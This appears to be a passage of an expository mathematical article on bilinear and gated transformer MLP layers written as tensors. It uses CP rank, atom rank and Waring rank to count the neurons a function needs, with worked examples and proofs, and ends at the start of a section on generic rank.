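# Tensor rank of neural network MLP layers and what it shows about how neurons are used

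## Multiplicative MLP layers as tensors, and three questions about neurons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is one of the two main building blocks of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. The other, attention, moves information between positions in a text. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, turning the vector (list of numbers) that represents it into another vector. MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, usually about two thirds according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026).

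Between its input and output, an MLP layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers, often several thousand, and the unit that computes each one is called a neuron. People who study what a network has learned want to know how a layer uses its neurons, including whether it needs all of them and whether a single neuron serves a separate function. Part of this can be studied exactly in layers whose neurons multiply two quantities together. Such a layer can be written as a tensor, which here means a three-way array of numbers, and each neuron supplies one term of a sum that equals the tensor. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of such terms that could add up to it, so knowing the rank helps answer whether the layer needs all its neurons.

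### Neurons and gates

Write $x$ for the input vector, with $d$ numbers in it, $p$ for the number of outputs, and $m$ for the layer's width, meaning its number of neurons. In the older kind of MLP layer, neuron $a$ has an input direction $u_a$ (a vector of $d$ weights) and an output direction $w_a$ (a vector of $p$ weights). It computes the weighted sum $u_a \cdot x$, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and adds that multiple of $w_a$ to the output. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The ReLU layer is then

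$$F_{\text{ReLU}}(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_a \, \max(0,\; u_a \cdot x).$$

Take the ReLU away and the whole sum collapses into one matrix times $x$, however many neurons there are.

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, gave each neuron a second input direction. Their network was convolutional, but the idea carries over unchanged to transformers. The neuron computes two weighted sums, squashes one of them into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and multiplies the two results. The squashed sum, called the gate, controls how much of the other sum passes through, from almost none when the gate is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1. Dauphin and colleagues pointed out that ReLU is already a crude gate, since $\max(0,z)$ equals $z$ times a switch that is on when $z$ is positive. ReLU's switch depends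 on the same sum it multiplies, whereas a second input direction lets the gate depend on a different feature of the input from the one the neuron passes on.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought gated layers into the transformer and tried several functions in place of the sigmoid. All of his variants have the form

$$F_{\text{gated}}(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_a \; g(u_a \cdot x)\,(v_a \cdot x),$$

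where $u_a$ and $v_a$ are the neuron's two input directions and $g$ is the gate function. Choosing ReLU for $g$ gives the layer called ReGLU. Choosing $g(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives SwiGLU. According to Tarasov and colleagues, gated layers are what modern language models use. A gated neuron costs three weight vectors where a ReLU neuron costs two, so Shazeer cut the width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep his comparison fair. (Neuron counts from different kinds of layer are therefore not like for like.) As to why gates help at all, he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".

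One member of this family has no gate function. Set $g(z) = z$ and what remains is the bilinear layer, which both Dauphin and colleagues and Shazeer trace to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton:

$$F(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_a \,(u_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x).$$

The layer is still nonlinear (doubling $x$ quadruples the output), and in Shazeer's tests it filled in missing text slightly better than a ReLU layer that used the same amount of compute. A neuron is tied if $u_a = v_a$, in which case it computes a square, $(u_a \cdot x)^2$. An untied neuron's two input directions may differ.

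### From weights to a tensor

To see the tensor, follow a single output of the bilinear layer, number $i$, and write the weighted sums out in full. The $i$-th entry of $w_a$ is $w_{ai}$, and likewise for $u$ and $v$:

$$F(x)_i = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_{ai} \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} u_{aj}x_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_{ak}x_k\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets produces one product $x_j x_k$ for every pair of inputs. Collect everything that multiplies the same pair:

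$$F(x)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \Big(\sum_{a=1}^{m} w_{ai}\,u_{aj}\,v_{ak}\Big)\, x_j x_k.$$

This step is exact, and the bracket contains only weights. We write it as $T_{ijk}$, the coefficient of the product of inputs $j$ and $k$ in output $i$. The $p \times d \times d$ array of these coefficients is the layer's weight tensor.

The sum inside the bracket has a standard name. The outer product $w \otimes u \otimes v$ of three vectors is the array whose entry at position $(i,j,k)$ is $w_i u_j v_k$, and an array of this form is a rank-one tensor. In this notation

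$$T = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_a \otimes u_a \otimes v_a ,$$

with one rank-one term per neuron. A sum of rank-one terms like this is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, define the CP rank of a tensor as the smallest number of terms in any such sum that equals the tensor exactly. For a two-way array the same definition gives the ordinary rank of a matrix.

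The trained weights already give a CP decomposition of $T$ with $m$ terms, so the CP rank of $T$ is at most $m$. The rank can be lower. For example, if two neurons share $u$ and $w$ but have different second input directions $v$ and $v'$, their terms add up to $w \otimes u \otimes (v + v')$, which one neuron can compute. The rank can also be lower than $m$ when no two neurons resemble each other, but those cases are much harder to spot.

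The rank of a matrix never exceeds its shorter side, but the CP rank of a tensor can exceed the tensor's dimensions, as Borsoi and colleagues note. Having more neurons than inputs therefore does not by itself make a layer wasteful. Each MLP layer in the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which Tarasov and colleagues use as their running example, has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 neurons. These layers are gated rather than bilinear, but a bilinear layer of the same shape would have about 176 million weights, while its weight tensor would have 4,096³ entries, or roughly 69 billion. The neurons would thus be a compressed way of storing the tensor.

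Some layers also add constants, called biases, to the weighted sums. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, fold these biases into the weights by appending a 1 to the input vector. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

### Only the symmetrised tensor affects the output

The weight tensor contains more than the function does. Since $x_j x_k$ and $x_k x_j$ are the same number, the output depends on $T_{ijk}$ and $T_{ikj}$ only through their sum. One can replace both by their average,

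$$S_{ijk} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(T_{ijk} + T_{ikj}),$$

and the layer's output stays exactly the same for every input. $S$ is the symmetrised tensor. The discarded remainder, $T - S$, changes sign when $j$ and $k$ trade places, so its contributions cancel in pairs.

The converse holds too. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a classical result called polarisation to show that two such layers compute the same function only if their symmetrised tensors agree. For a bilinear layer the argument fits on one line. Expanding $F(x+y) - F(x) - F(y)$ leaves only the cross terms between $x$ and $y$, and these equal

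$$F(x+y)_i - F(x)_i - F(y)_i = 2\sum_{j,k} S_{ijk}\,x_j y_k .$$

Feed in inputs that are zero except for a single 1, and every entry of $S$ comes out. Knowing the function thus means knowing $S$, while the individual weights remain open. (The function here means the output on all possible inputs. Two layers can agree on every example in a data set and still have different symmetrised tensors.)

Looking at one output direction at a time often helps. For a direction $q$ in the output space, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5, the weighted combination $Q_{jk} = \sum_i q_i S_{ijk}$ gives a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix $Q$. The output along $q$ is then $x^\top Q x$. Pearce and colleagues call $Q$ an interaction matrix because its entries give how strongly each pair of inputs acts together on the chosen output.

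Symmetrising has a side effect that matters for counting. A neuron contributes a single rank-one term $w \otimes u \otimes v$ to $T$, but to $S$ it contributes

$$w \otimes \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \otimes v + v \otimes u),$$

which takes two rank-one terms unless $u$ and $v$ are parallel. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, call this object the neuron's effective atom, and they count atoms instead of rank-one terms. The atom rank of a symmetrised tensor is the smallest number of neurons of a given type, tied or untied, that reproduces it exactly.

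### A worked example

For example, a layer with two inputs and one output might compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Because it has a single output, its tensor is a $2 \times 2$ matrix, and its CP rank is the matrix rank.

Two tied neurons compute this function. One has both input directions equal to $(1,0)$ and output weight $1$, so it contributes $x_1^2$. The other has both input directions equal to $(0,1)$ and output weight $-1$, so it contributes $-x_2^2$. Their weight tensor is

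$$T_{\text{tied}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is already symmetric and has rank 2.

A single untied neuron also computes it, because $x_1^2 - x_2^2 = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. Let $u = (1,1)$, $v = (1,-1)$ and the output weight be 1. On the input $(3,2)$ the neuron gives $5 \times 1 = 5$, and $9 - 4$ is 5 as well. Its weight tensor looks quite different:

$$T_{\text{untied}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

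This matrix has rank 1 because one neuron produced it. The second matrix on the right contributes nothing, because applying it to any $x$ gives $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1 = 0$. The first is the symmetrised tensor, which is identical to the one from the tied layer and has rank 2.

So the symmetrised tensor has CP rank 2 and untied atom rank 1. Its tied atom rank is 2, because one tied neuron computes a multiple of a single square, which can't be positive for some inputs and negative for others. Using the CP rank of the symmetrised tensor as the number of neurons needed would therefore give the correct count for tied neurons here, but twice the correct count for untied ones.

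Two is also the largest possible ratio of CP rank to untied atom rank, because symmetrising turns each untied neuron into at most two rank-one terms. The untied atom rank is never larger than the CP rank, because any CP decomposition of the symmetrised tensor can serve directly as the weights of an untied layer. How many neurons untying saves for a particular function depends on its mix of positive and negative squares; for $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ it saves none.

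### Superposition and Sharkey's note

Bilinear layers were a minor entry in a table of architectures until they drew the interest of interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. These researchers had difficulty because neurons make poor units of explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes a neuron that is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things: city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

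A leading explanation of why this happens comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a network represents each feature, meaning a useful property of its input, as a direction in its vectors. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. But when only a few features are present in any one input, most of the possible interference never occurs, and the network can gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it results in features sitting in overlapping combinations of neurons. The evidence came from deliberately small models. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to carry over to real networks,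 but were much less sure about the detailed geometry they had found.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, took superposition as his starting point and proposed changing the layer. He objected that one cannot say in advance which neurons in a ReLU layer will be on. The layer amounts to a linear map followed by on/off switches whose settings depend on $x$. Finding those settings for a given input requires running the layer, which is the computation we are trying to explain. A bilinear layer replaces the switches with the weighted sums $u_a \cdot x$, which are linear in $x$.

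It follows that features interact only in pairs. If the input is a sum of features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ with strengths $c_1, c_2, \dots$, then the output is

$$F\Big(\sum_r c_r f_r\Big)_i = \sum_{r}\sum_{s} c_r c_s \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, (f_r)_j (f_s)_k .$$

With ten features present, there are 55 distinct pairs, counting each feature with itself, and the output is the sum of their contributions. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Sharkey hoped that the pairwise structure of multiplicative layers would let researchers study how a layer builds features out of simpler ones, without having to list every feature of a large model (there might be exponentially many). This would be like understanding a program from its code without tracing every run.

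He labelled that part speculative. He also warned that, as far as he knew, bilinear layers had been seen to perform well only in models of about 120 million parameters, and he left open how best to analyse the tensor. He suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition rather than the CP form that the neurons already provide. This decomposition finds orthogonal directions for each slot of the tensor and a core array of coefficients that link them. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) names his note as its inspiration, and Sharkey co-authored the work by Pearce and colleagues, who trained bilinear networks and studied their interaction matrices. Arefin and colleagues focused on the CP form and asked how many neurons it requires.

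They also extended the picture to layers with a nonlinear gate function. A ReGLU layer is exactly bilinear within each region of inputs that share the same on/off pattern of neurons, and its tensor there is the sum of the terms of the neurons that are on. The tensor changes from region to region, so there is one tensor per region instead of one per layer. SwiGLU has no such regions, but near $x = 0$ one can expand its gate as a power series, $z\,\sigma(z) = z/2 + z^2/4 - \dots$, and treat each degree separately. The first term gives half the bilinear tensor of the same weights, the second gives a four-way tensor with terms $w_a \otimes u_a \otimes u_a \otimes v_a$, and later terms give tensors of higher order. All these tensors share the same $m$ neurons, so a width large enough for each degree alone may still be too small for the whole function.

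### Three senses of neuron usage

Superposition and tensor rank both seem to concern how a layer uses its neurons, so results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. Splitting the question "how many neurons does the layer use?" into separate questions clears up much of the confusion.

One question is how many neurons the function needs, meaning the smallest width at which some choice of weights computes it exactly. The answer depends on the function and the type of neuron, not on the weights that training produced. For a bilinear layer, this width is by definition the atom rank of the symmetrised tensor, and CP rank determines the untied atom rank to within a factor of two.

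A different question is how many neurons one mechanism is spread over. I tentatively use "mechanism" to mean whatever a person wants to describe as a unit. In a bilinear layer, the interaction matrix for one output direction is a convenient stand-in.

Each neuron adds a matrix of rank at most two, so an interaction matrix of rank $r$ needs at least $r/2$ neurons. Rank gives no upper limit on the number of neurons, because replacing a neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of the output weight, spreads the mechanism over ten neurons without changing the tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require their measure of similarity between networks to ignore whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many. This invariance makes the symmetrised tensor a good tool for comparing functions, but it also means that only the weights show how a mechanism is spread over neurons.

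Another question is how many neurons matter on a single input. Sparsity concerns this question, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes superposition as workable because only a small subset of features is active on any given input. Rank cannot answer it, because the definition of rank does not involve an input. For example, two tied neurons or one untied neuron can compute the function $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, and its rank is the same in both cases. On the input $(1,0)$, only one of the two tied neurons has a nonzero output. On $(1,1)$, both do and their contributions cancel, whereas the untied neuron outputs zero because one of its factors is zero.

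A simple example shows that the three numbers can differ. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, output $i$ equals $x_i^2$, and one tied neuron computes each square. The function needs 1,000 neurons, because each neuron can move the output only along its own output direction and the outputs span 1,000 dimensions. Each output, treated as a mechanism, uses one neuron. If each data vector has ten nonzero entries, ten neurons matter on each input. If we then split every neuron into five copies, each with a fifth of the output weight, the function still needs 1,000 neurons, but each mechanism uses five and fifty matter on each input.

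## Theorems on how many neurons a function needs

Arefin and colleagues proved exactly how many neurons are needed for each quadratic function with one output and for a family of products of higher degree. They wanted to know what a layer gains when each neuron has two input directions instead of one. They call the direction that feeds the gate the detector, $u_a$, and the direction whose signal the gate lets through the value, $v_a$. A tied neuron has to use one direction for both.

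Language models use both tied and untied neurons. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons are untied. A squared ReLU neuron computes $\max(0, u\cdot x)^2$, which equals $\max(0,u\cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$, so it is a ReGLU neuron with its two directions tied. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) gives NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an example of models that use squared ReLU.

Gate functions can produce products of more than two inputs, so we need a notion of atom rank for every degree. Take a polynomial $F$ whose terms all have degree $k$. Its untied atom rank, $r_{\text{untied}}(F)$, is the smallest $m$ for which some choice of weights gives

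$$F(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_a\,(u_a\cdot x)^{k-1}(v_a\cdot x).$$

The tied atom rank of $F$, $r_{\text{tied}}(F)$, is the smallest $m$ that works when $v_a = u_a$ for every neuron, so that each term becomes $w_a\,(u_a\cdot x)^k$. At $k=2$, the two ranks are the widths of bilinear layers. An untied layer may contain tied neurons, so the untied rank is at most the tied rank.

### Quadratic functions

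A quadratic function with one output has the form $f(x) = x^\top M x$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$, its eigenvectors, along which the function becomes a weighted sum of squares:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. Let $n_+$ be the number of positive eigenvalues and $n_-$ the number of negative ones. (Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing.) Arefin and colleagues proved that

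$$r_{\text{tied}}(f) = n_+ + n_-, \qquad r_{\text{untied}}(f) = \max(n_+,\, n_-).$$

The sum above is a tied layer with one neuron for each nonzero eigenvalue. Fewer tied neurons can't work, because each adds a matrix of rank one and $M$ has rank $n_+ + n_-$.

For untied neurons, the proof starts from the difference of two squares:

$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = \tfrac14\big((u+v)\cdot x\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big((u-v)\cdot x\big)^2 .$$

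One untied neuron therefore contributes at most one positive square and one negative square, so $m$ untied neurons contribute at most $m$ of each. Suppose $m < n_+$. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span an $n_+$-dimensional space, and $f$ is positive everywhere in it except at zero. Setting all the positive squares to zero imposes at most $m$ linear conditions, so some nonzero $x$ in that space satisfies them all. At that $x$, only negative squares remain, so the layer's output is at most zero while $f(x)$ is positive. Hence $m \ge n_+$, and the same argument with the signs reversed gives $m \ge n_-$.

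To reach this minimum, run the identity backwards. Pair an eigenvector $q$ that has positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ with an eigenvector $p$ that has negative eigenvalue $-\mu$. Then

$$\lambda (q\cdot x)^2 - \mu (p\cdot x)^2 = \big(\sqrt{\lambda}\,q\cdot x + \sqrt{\mu}\,p\cdot x\big)\big(\sqrt{\lambda}\,q\cdot x - \sqrt{\mu}\,p\cdot x\big),$$

which is one untied neuron. Pair off as many as possible and give each leftover eigenvector a neuron of its own. The total is the larger of $n_+$ and $n_-$.

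Untying thus saves $\min(n_+, n_-)$ neurons. It saves none when all the eigenvalues have the same sign, because there are no opposite-sign pairs. It saves the most, half the width, when there are equally many positive and negative eigenvalues.

### An example with four inputs

Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

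Its eigenvalues are $9$, $1$, $-1$ and $-1$, with eigenvectors

$$q_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad q_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad p_1 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad p_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

So $n_+ = n_- = 2$. The function needs four tied neurons, one for each square in

$$f(x) = 9(q_1\cdot x)^2 + (q_2\cdot x)^2 - (p_1\cdot x)^2 - (p_2\cdot x)^2 .$$

Two untied neurons are enough. Pairing $q_1$ with $p_1$ gives the input directions $3q_1 + p_1 = (2,1,2,1)$ and $3q_1 - p_1 = (1,2,1,2)$. Pairing $q_2$ with $p_2$ gives $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$. Therefore

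$$f(x) = (2x_1+x_2+2x_3+x_4)(x_1+2x_2+x_3+2x_4) + (x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_4).$$

On the input $(1,2,0,1)$, the two untied neurons give $5\times 7 = 35$ and $1\times 1 = 1$, which sum to 36. The four tied neurons also sum to $36 + 1 - 1 - 0 = 36$.

Untying saves neurons but hardly any weights here. The tied layer has 16 input weights and 4 output weights, and the untied layer has 16 and 2. Untying saves a larger share of the weights when a layer has more outputs. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, half as many untied neurons would have three quarters as many weights as the tied neurons.

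The theorem covers one output at a time, so for a layer with several outputs it gives only a lower bound on the number of neurons. For any output direction, the layer needs at least as many neurons as the quadratic function along that direction, since ignoring the other outputs can't make the task harder. The layer may need more, because outputs can't always share neurons. Suppose a layer has the outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$. Any weighted combination of them is $x_1$ times a linear expression, which one untied neuron can compute. The layer still needs two neurons, because a single neuron can only change the output along one direction.

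In a layer with biases, the input has an extra entry of 1, so the linear function $x_1$ can be written as the product $x_1 \cdot 1$, which takes one untied neuron. With tied neurons it takes two, as in $x_1 = \tfrac14(x_1+1)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-1)^2$.

### Higher degrees and Waring rank

At degree $k$, a tied neuron with one output computes a multiple of the $k$-th power of a linear expression. The tied atom rank of a polynomial is therefore the smallest number of such powers, with positive or negative coefficients, that add up to it. Algebraists call this number the Waring rank, after Waring's problem in number theory. *Maximum Waring ranks of monomials* (2013) describes it as an extension of matrix rank to higher degrees. At degree two, the Waring rank equals the matrix rank.

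No general formula exists for it, but there is one for monomials, which are products of powers of the inputs such as $x_1^2x_2$. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Waring rank of the sum of pairwise coprime monomials*, proved that if the exponents are $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$, the rank is

$$(a_2+1)(a_3+1)\cdots(a_n+1),$$

where the smallest exponent drops out. Their proof allows complex coefficients. Neurons have real weights, and that restriction can raise the count: $x_1^2x_2^2$ is a sum of three complex fourth powers but needs four real ones. Carlini, Kummer and colleagues (2016), in *On the real rank of monomials*, showed that the real and complex ranks agree exactly when the smallest exponent is one.

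That condition holds for the monomial $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, whose exponents are $1$ and $k-1$. Its Waring rank is $k$, so it needs $k$ tied neurons. One untied neuron computes it, with $x_1$ as the detector and $x_2$ as the value. At degree three, for instance, the tied version is

$$x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac16\big[(x_1+x_2)^3 - (x_1-x_2)^3 - 2x_2^3\big].$$

*Monomials as sums of powers* (Boij, Carlini and Geramita, 2010) uses derivatives to show why fewer than $k$ powers of linear expressions can't sum to $x_1^{k-1}x_2$. Each linear expression in two variables has a direction along which it doesn't change, so differentiating in that direction sends every power of it to zero. If $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ were a sum of $k-1$ powers of linear expressions, no two of them proportional, differentiating once along each of the $k-1$ matching directions would turn the sum into zero.

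We now apply the same derivatives to the monomial. Their product expands into a sum of terms $\partial_1^{\,k-1-j}\partial_2^{\,j}$, where $\partial_1$ and $\partial_2$ differentiate by $x_1$ and $x_2$. The $j=0$ term turns the monomial into a multiple of $x_2$, the $j=1$ term turns it into a multiple of $x_1$, and the others give zero. For the result to vanish, the coefficients of the first two terms must both be zero. Every remaining term contains $\partial_2^{\,2}$, so at least two of the $k-1$ directions must be the $x_2$ direction. Two of the linear expressions would then be multiples of $x_1$, and hence of each other, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out fewer powers, because one can add powers with coefficient zero.

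A factor of $k$ is also the most that untying can ever save at degree $k$. If an untied neuron's two directions aren't parallel, a change of coordinates turns its product into $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, and $k$ tied neurons can replace it. If they are parallel, one tied neuron will do. Replacing every neuron in this way gives the general bound of Arefin and colleagues:

$$r_{\text{untied}}(F) \le r_{\text{tied}}(F) \le k\, r_{\text{untied}}(F).$$

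Larger functions can also reach the upper limit. A sum of $s$ monomials of this shape, each with its own two variables, needs $s$ untied neurons but $ks$ tied ones. At degree three, a sum of ten such monomials needs 10 untied neurons or 30 tied ones. At the other extreme, a pure power such as $x_1^k$ needs one neuron of either type.

Products of many different inputs are expensive for both types. The formula gives $x_1x_2x_3$ a Waring rank of $2\times 2 = 4$. Two untied neurons suffice, since

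$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac14 (x_2+x_3)^2x_1 - \tfrac14 (x_2-x_3)^2x_1 ,$$

and one cannot, because its output would contain a squared factor. For a product of $k$ different inputs the tied count is $2^{k-1}$, and by the general bound the untied count is at least $2^{k-1}/k$. Multiplying ten inputs together at degree ten takes 512 tied neurons and at least 52 untied ones. Untying helps when one signal acts repeatedly and another acts once; it does little against this exponential growth.

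All these counts are for representing a function exactly. Two tied neurons can approximate $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ to any accuracy at any degree $k$ (its tied border rank is two), but for $k \ge 3$ their weights must grow without bound as the error approaches zero.

### ReGLU and squared ReLU

A ReLU-gated layer is piecewise quadratic, as Queiruga (2026) points out in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*. The quadratic theorem therefore applies within each region of inputs where every neuron stays either on or off. ReGLU neurons count as untied and squared ReLU neurons as tied. If the layer computes the four-input function above throughout one of these regions, at least two ReGLU neurons or four squared ReLU neurons must be on there.

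The layer as a whole needs more, because neurons that are on in one region are off in another. Without biases, a neuron that is on at $x$ is off at $-x$. Pick an $x$ that puts no neuron exactly at its switching point. The neurons that are on near $x$ and those that are on near $-x$ are then two separate groups, and each group has to reproduce the full quadratic function by itself. So a layer that computes a quadratic function on all inputs needs at least twice its atom rank. Arefin and colleagues give the identities that reach this minimum:

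$$\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z, \qquad \max(0,z)^2 + \max(0,-z)^2 = z^2 .$$

Two ReGLU neurons with opposite detectors make one bilinear neuron, and two squared ReLU neurons make one square. The four-input function therefore needs four ReGLU neurons or eight squared ReLU neurons. The ratio of tied to untied neurons stays the same, but the atom rank is only half the true width.

### SwiGLU

SwiGLU has no on/off regions, so Arefin and colleagues compare functions through their Taylor expansions at zero. The expansion of its gate function $z\,\sigma(z)$, known as SiLU, begins

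$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac14 z^2 - \tfrac1{48}z^4 + \dots$$

and after the first term contains only even powers. Multiplying by $v_a\cdot x$ raises each degree by one, so the layer produces terms of degree 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. These are its active degrees.

If a layer of $m$ neurons computes a function $F$ exactly, the two have equal Taylor terms at every degree. At each active degree $k$, the layer's term is a sum of at most $m$ atoms. Writing $F^{(k)}$ for the degree-$k$ part of $F$, it follows that

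$$m \;\ge\; r_{\text{untied}}\big(F^{(k)}\big) \quad \text{for every active degree } k .$$

The tied version of SwiGLU obeys the same inequality with tied rank. $F$ must have no terms at the inactive degrees. For example, a SwiGLU layer without biases can't compute a function whose expansion at zero has a degree-four part, whatever the layer's width.

Mijoski and Karbevski proved that ReGLU, squared ReLU, SwiGLU and GeGLU (a close relative of SwiGLU) layers without biases can't produce a linear term either. Near zero, the output of such a layer shrinks at least as fast as the square of the input, while a linear function shrinks only in proportion to the input. They were interested in the transformer's skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. None of these layers can reproduce that addition exactly, however many neurons it has.

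A width that passes the test at every degree can still be too small. Arefin and colleagues give the example

$$G(x) = \big[\text{SiLU}(x_1) + \text{SiLU}(2x_1)\big]\,x_2 .$$

Two SwiGLU neurons compute it, by construction. Its expansion is

$$G(x) = \tfrac32\,x_1x_2 + \tfrac54\,x_1^2x_2 - \tfrac{17}{48}\,x_1^4x_2 + \dots,$$

where the 3, 5 and 17 come from $1+2$, $1+2^2$ and $1+2^4$. At every active degree $k$ the term is a multiple of $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, so its untied atom rank is one and the degree-by-degree bound asks for a single neuron.

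$G$ needs two neurons because one cannot match its first three terms. The first term, $x_1x_2$, factors in only one way, so a single neuron's two directions must lie along $x_1$ and $x_2$. The second term contains $x_1$ twice, which makes $x_1$ the detector. The neuron must therefore have the form $A\,\text{SiLU}(s x_1)\,x_2$, whose first three coefficients are $As/2$, $As^2/4$ and $-As^4/48$. Matching the first two requires $As = 3$ and $As^2 = 5$, so $s = 5/3$ and $A = 9/5$. This gives $As^4 = 125/9$, or about 13.9, but $G$ requires 17.

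In practice, the second neuron makes little difference here. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $G$ is about 2.49 and the best candidate from the calculation gives 2.52. For large positive $x_1$, both approach $3x_1x_2$. The theorem requires exact equality, so even a small mismatch in one coefficient means another neuron is needed.

The gap between the bound and the true width can still be arbitrarily large. A lemma of Mijoski and Karbevski implies that SiLU functions of $x_1$ at different positive scales are linearly independent. A sum of $n$ neurons that have $x_2$ as their value and $x_1$ at $n$ different positive scales as their detector has atom rank one at every active degree, but no smaller set of neurons that gate on $x_1$ and pass $x_2$ can reproduce it.

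Some functions, such as the cubic $x_1^2x_2$, satisfy the bound at width one but cannot be computed by a SwiGLU layer of any finite width. Because $|\text{SiLU}(z)| \le |z|$, the layer's output grows at most quadratically with the size of its input, while the cubic grows faster.

To compute a quadratic function, a SwiGLU layer needs at least twice as many neurons as the function's atom rank, the same minimum as for ReGLU. That number is enough because $\text{SiLU}(z) - \text{SiLU}(-z) = z$, so two SwiGLU neurons can make one bilinear neuron. To show that fewer are not enough, we can multiply the input by a very large number $t$ and divide the output by $t^2$, which leaves a quadratic function unchanged but makes every SiLU gate approach a ReLU. A SwiGLU layer that computed the function with fewer neurons would therefore yield a ReGLU layer that did so too, which the argument about $x$ and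 $-x$ rules out.

### The input distribution and training

These theorems require equality on every possible input, but a trained network only receives inputs from some distribution. If the first and third inputs in the four-input example were always equal, the neuron that computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_4)$ would output zero on every data point. One untied neuron would then be enough to compute the function on the data, although two are needed to compute it on every input.

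Even on inputs that fill the whole space, some neurons can matter far less than others. Suppose the four inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a quadratic function with symmetric matrix $H$, the average squared output is twice the sum of $H$'s squared entries plus the square of the sum of its diagonal. For the example, this is $2\times 84 + 8^2 = 232$. Dropping the second untied neuron leaves an average squared error of 4, or under 2 per cent of the total. In the tied layer, keeping only the neuron with eigenvalue 9 leaves an error of 7, or about 3 per cent. If an error of about 3 per cent is acceptable, the function needs only one neuron of either type, instead of two untied or four tied neurons.

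*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for single-output layers of tied neurons that compute powers, minimising the average squared error amounts to finding the nearest tensor of low rank. The moments of the input distribution (averages of products of inputs) determine how distance is measured. The same target can therefore have different best approximations under different data. Its atom rank doesn't depend on the data, because it involves no distance.

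The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the weights they prove to exist. Arjevani and colleagues show that even very wide layers of this kind can have bad local minima, where no small change in the weights reduces the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Some of these minima attract enough starting weights that training from a random start can end there. For quadratic neurons, there are generally exponentially more points where the gradient is zero under other input distributions than under a Gaussian one, so results about training on Gaussian inputs may be too optimistic. A trained layer may therefore fail to fit a function at a width that a theorem proves sufficient, and this failure would not be evidence that the function needs more neurons.

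## What rank can and cannot establish: generic rank, uniqueness, approximation and computation

The last section gave exact atom ranks for quadratic functions with one output and for a few families of products. A trained bilinear layer has hundreds of outputs, and no general formula gives its atom rank. We can still work out what rank to expect, whether a different set of neurons could compute the same function, and what we can establish by computation about a particular layer. The running example is a bilinear layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 untied neurons.

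### Generic rank

The symmetrised tensor of such a layer has one free coefficient for every output and every unordered pair of inputs, counting each input paired with itself:

$$512 \times \frac{512 \times 513}{2} = 67{,}239{,}936 .$$

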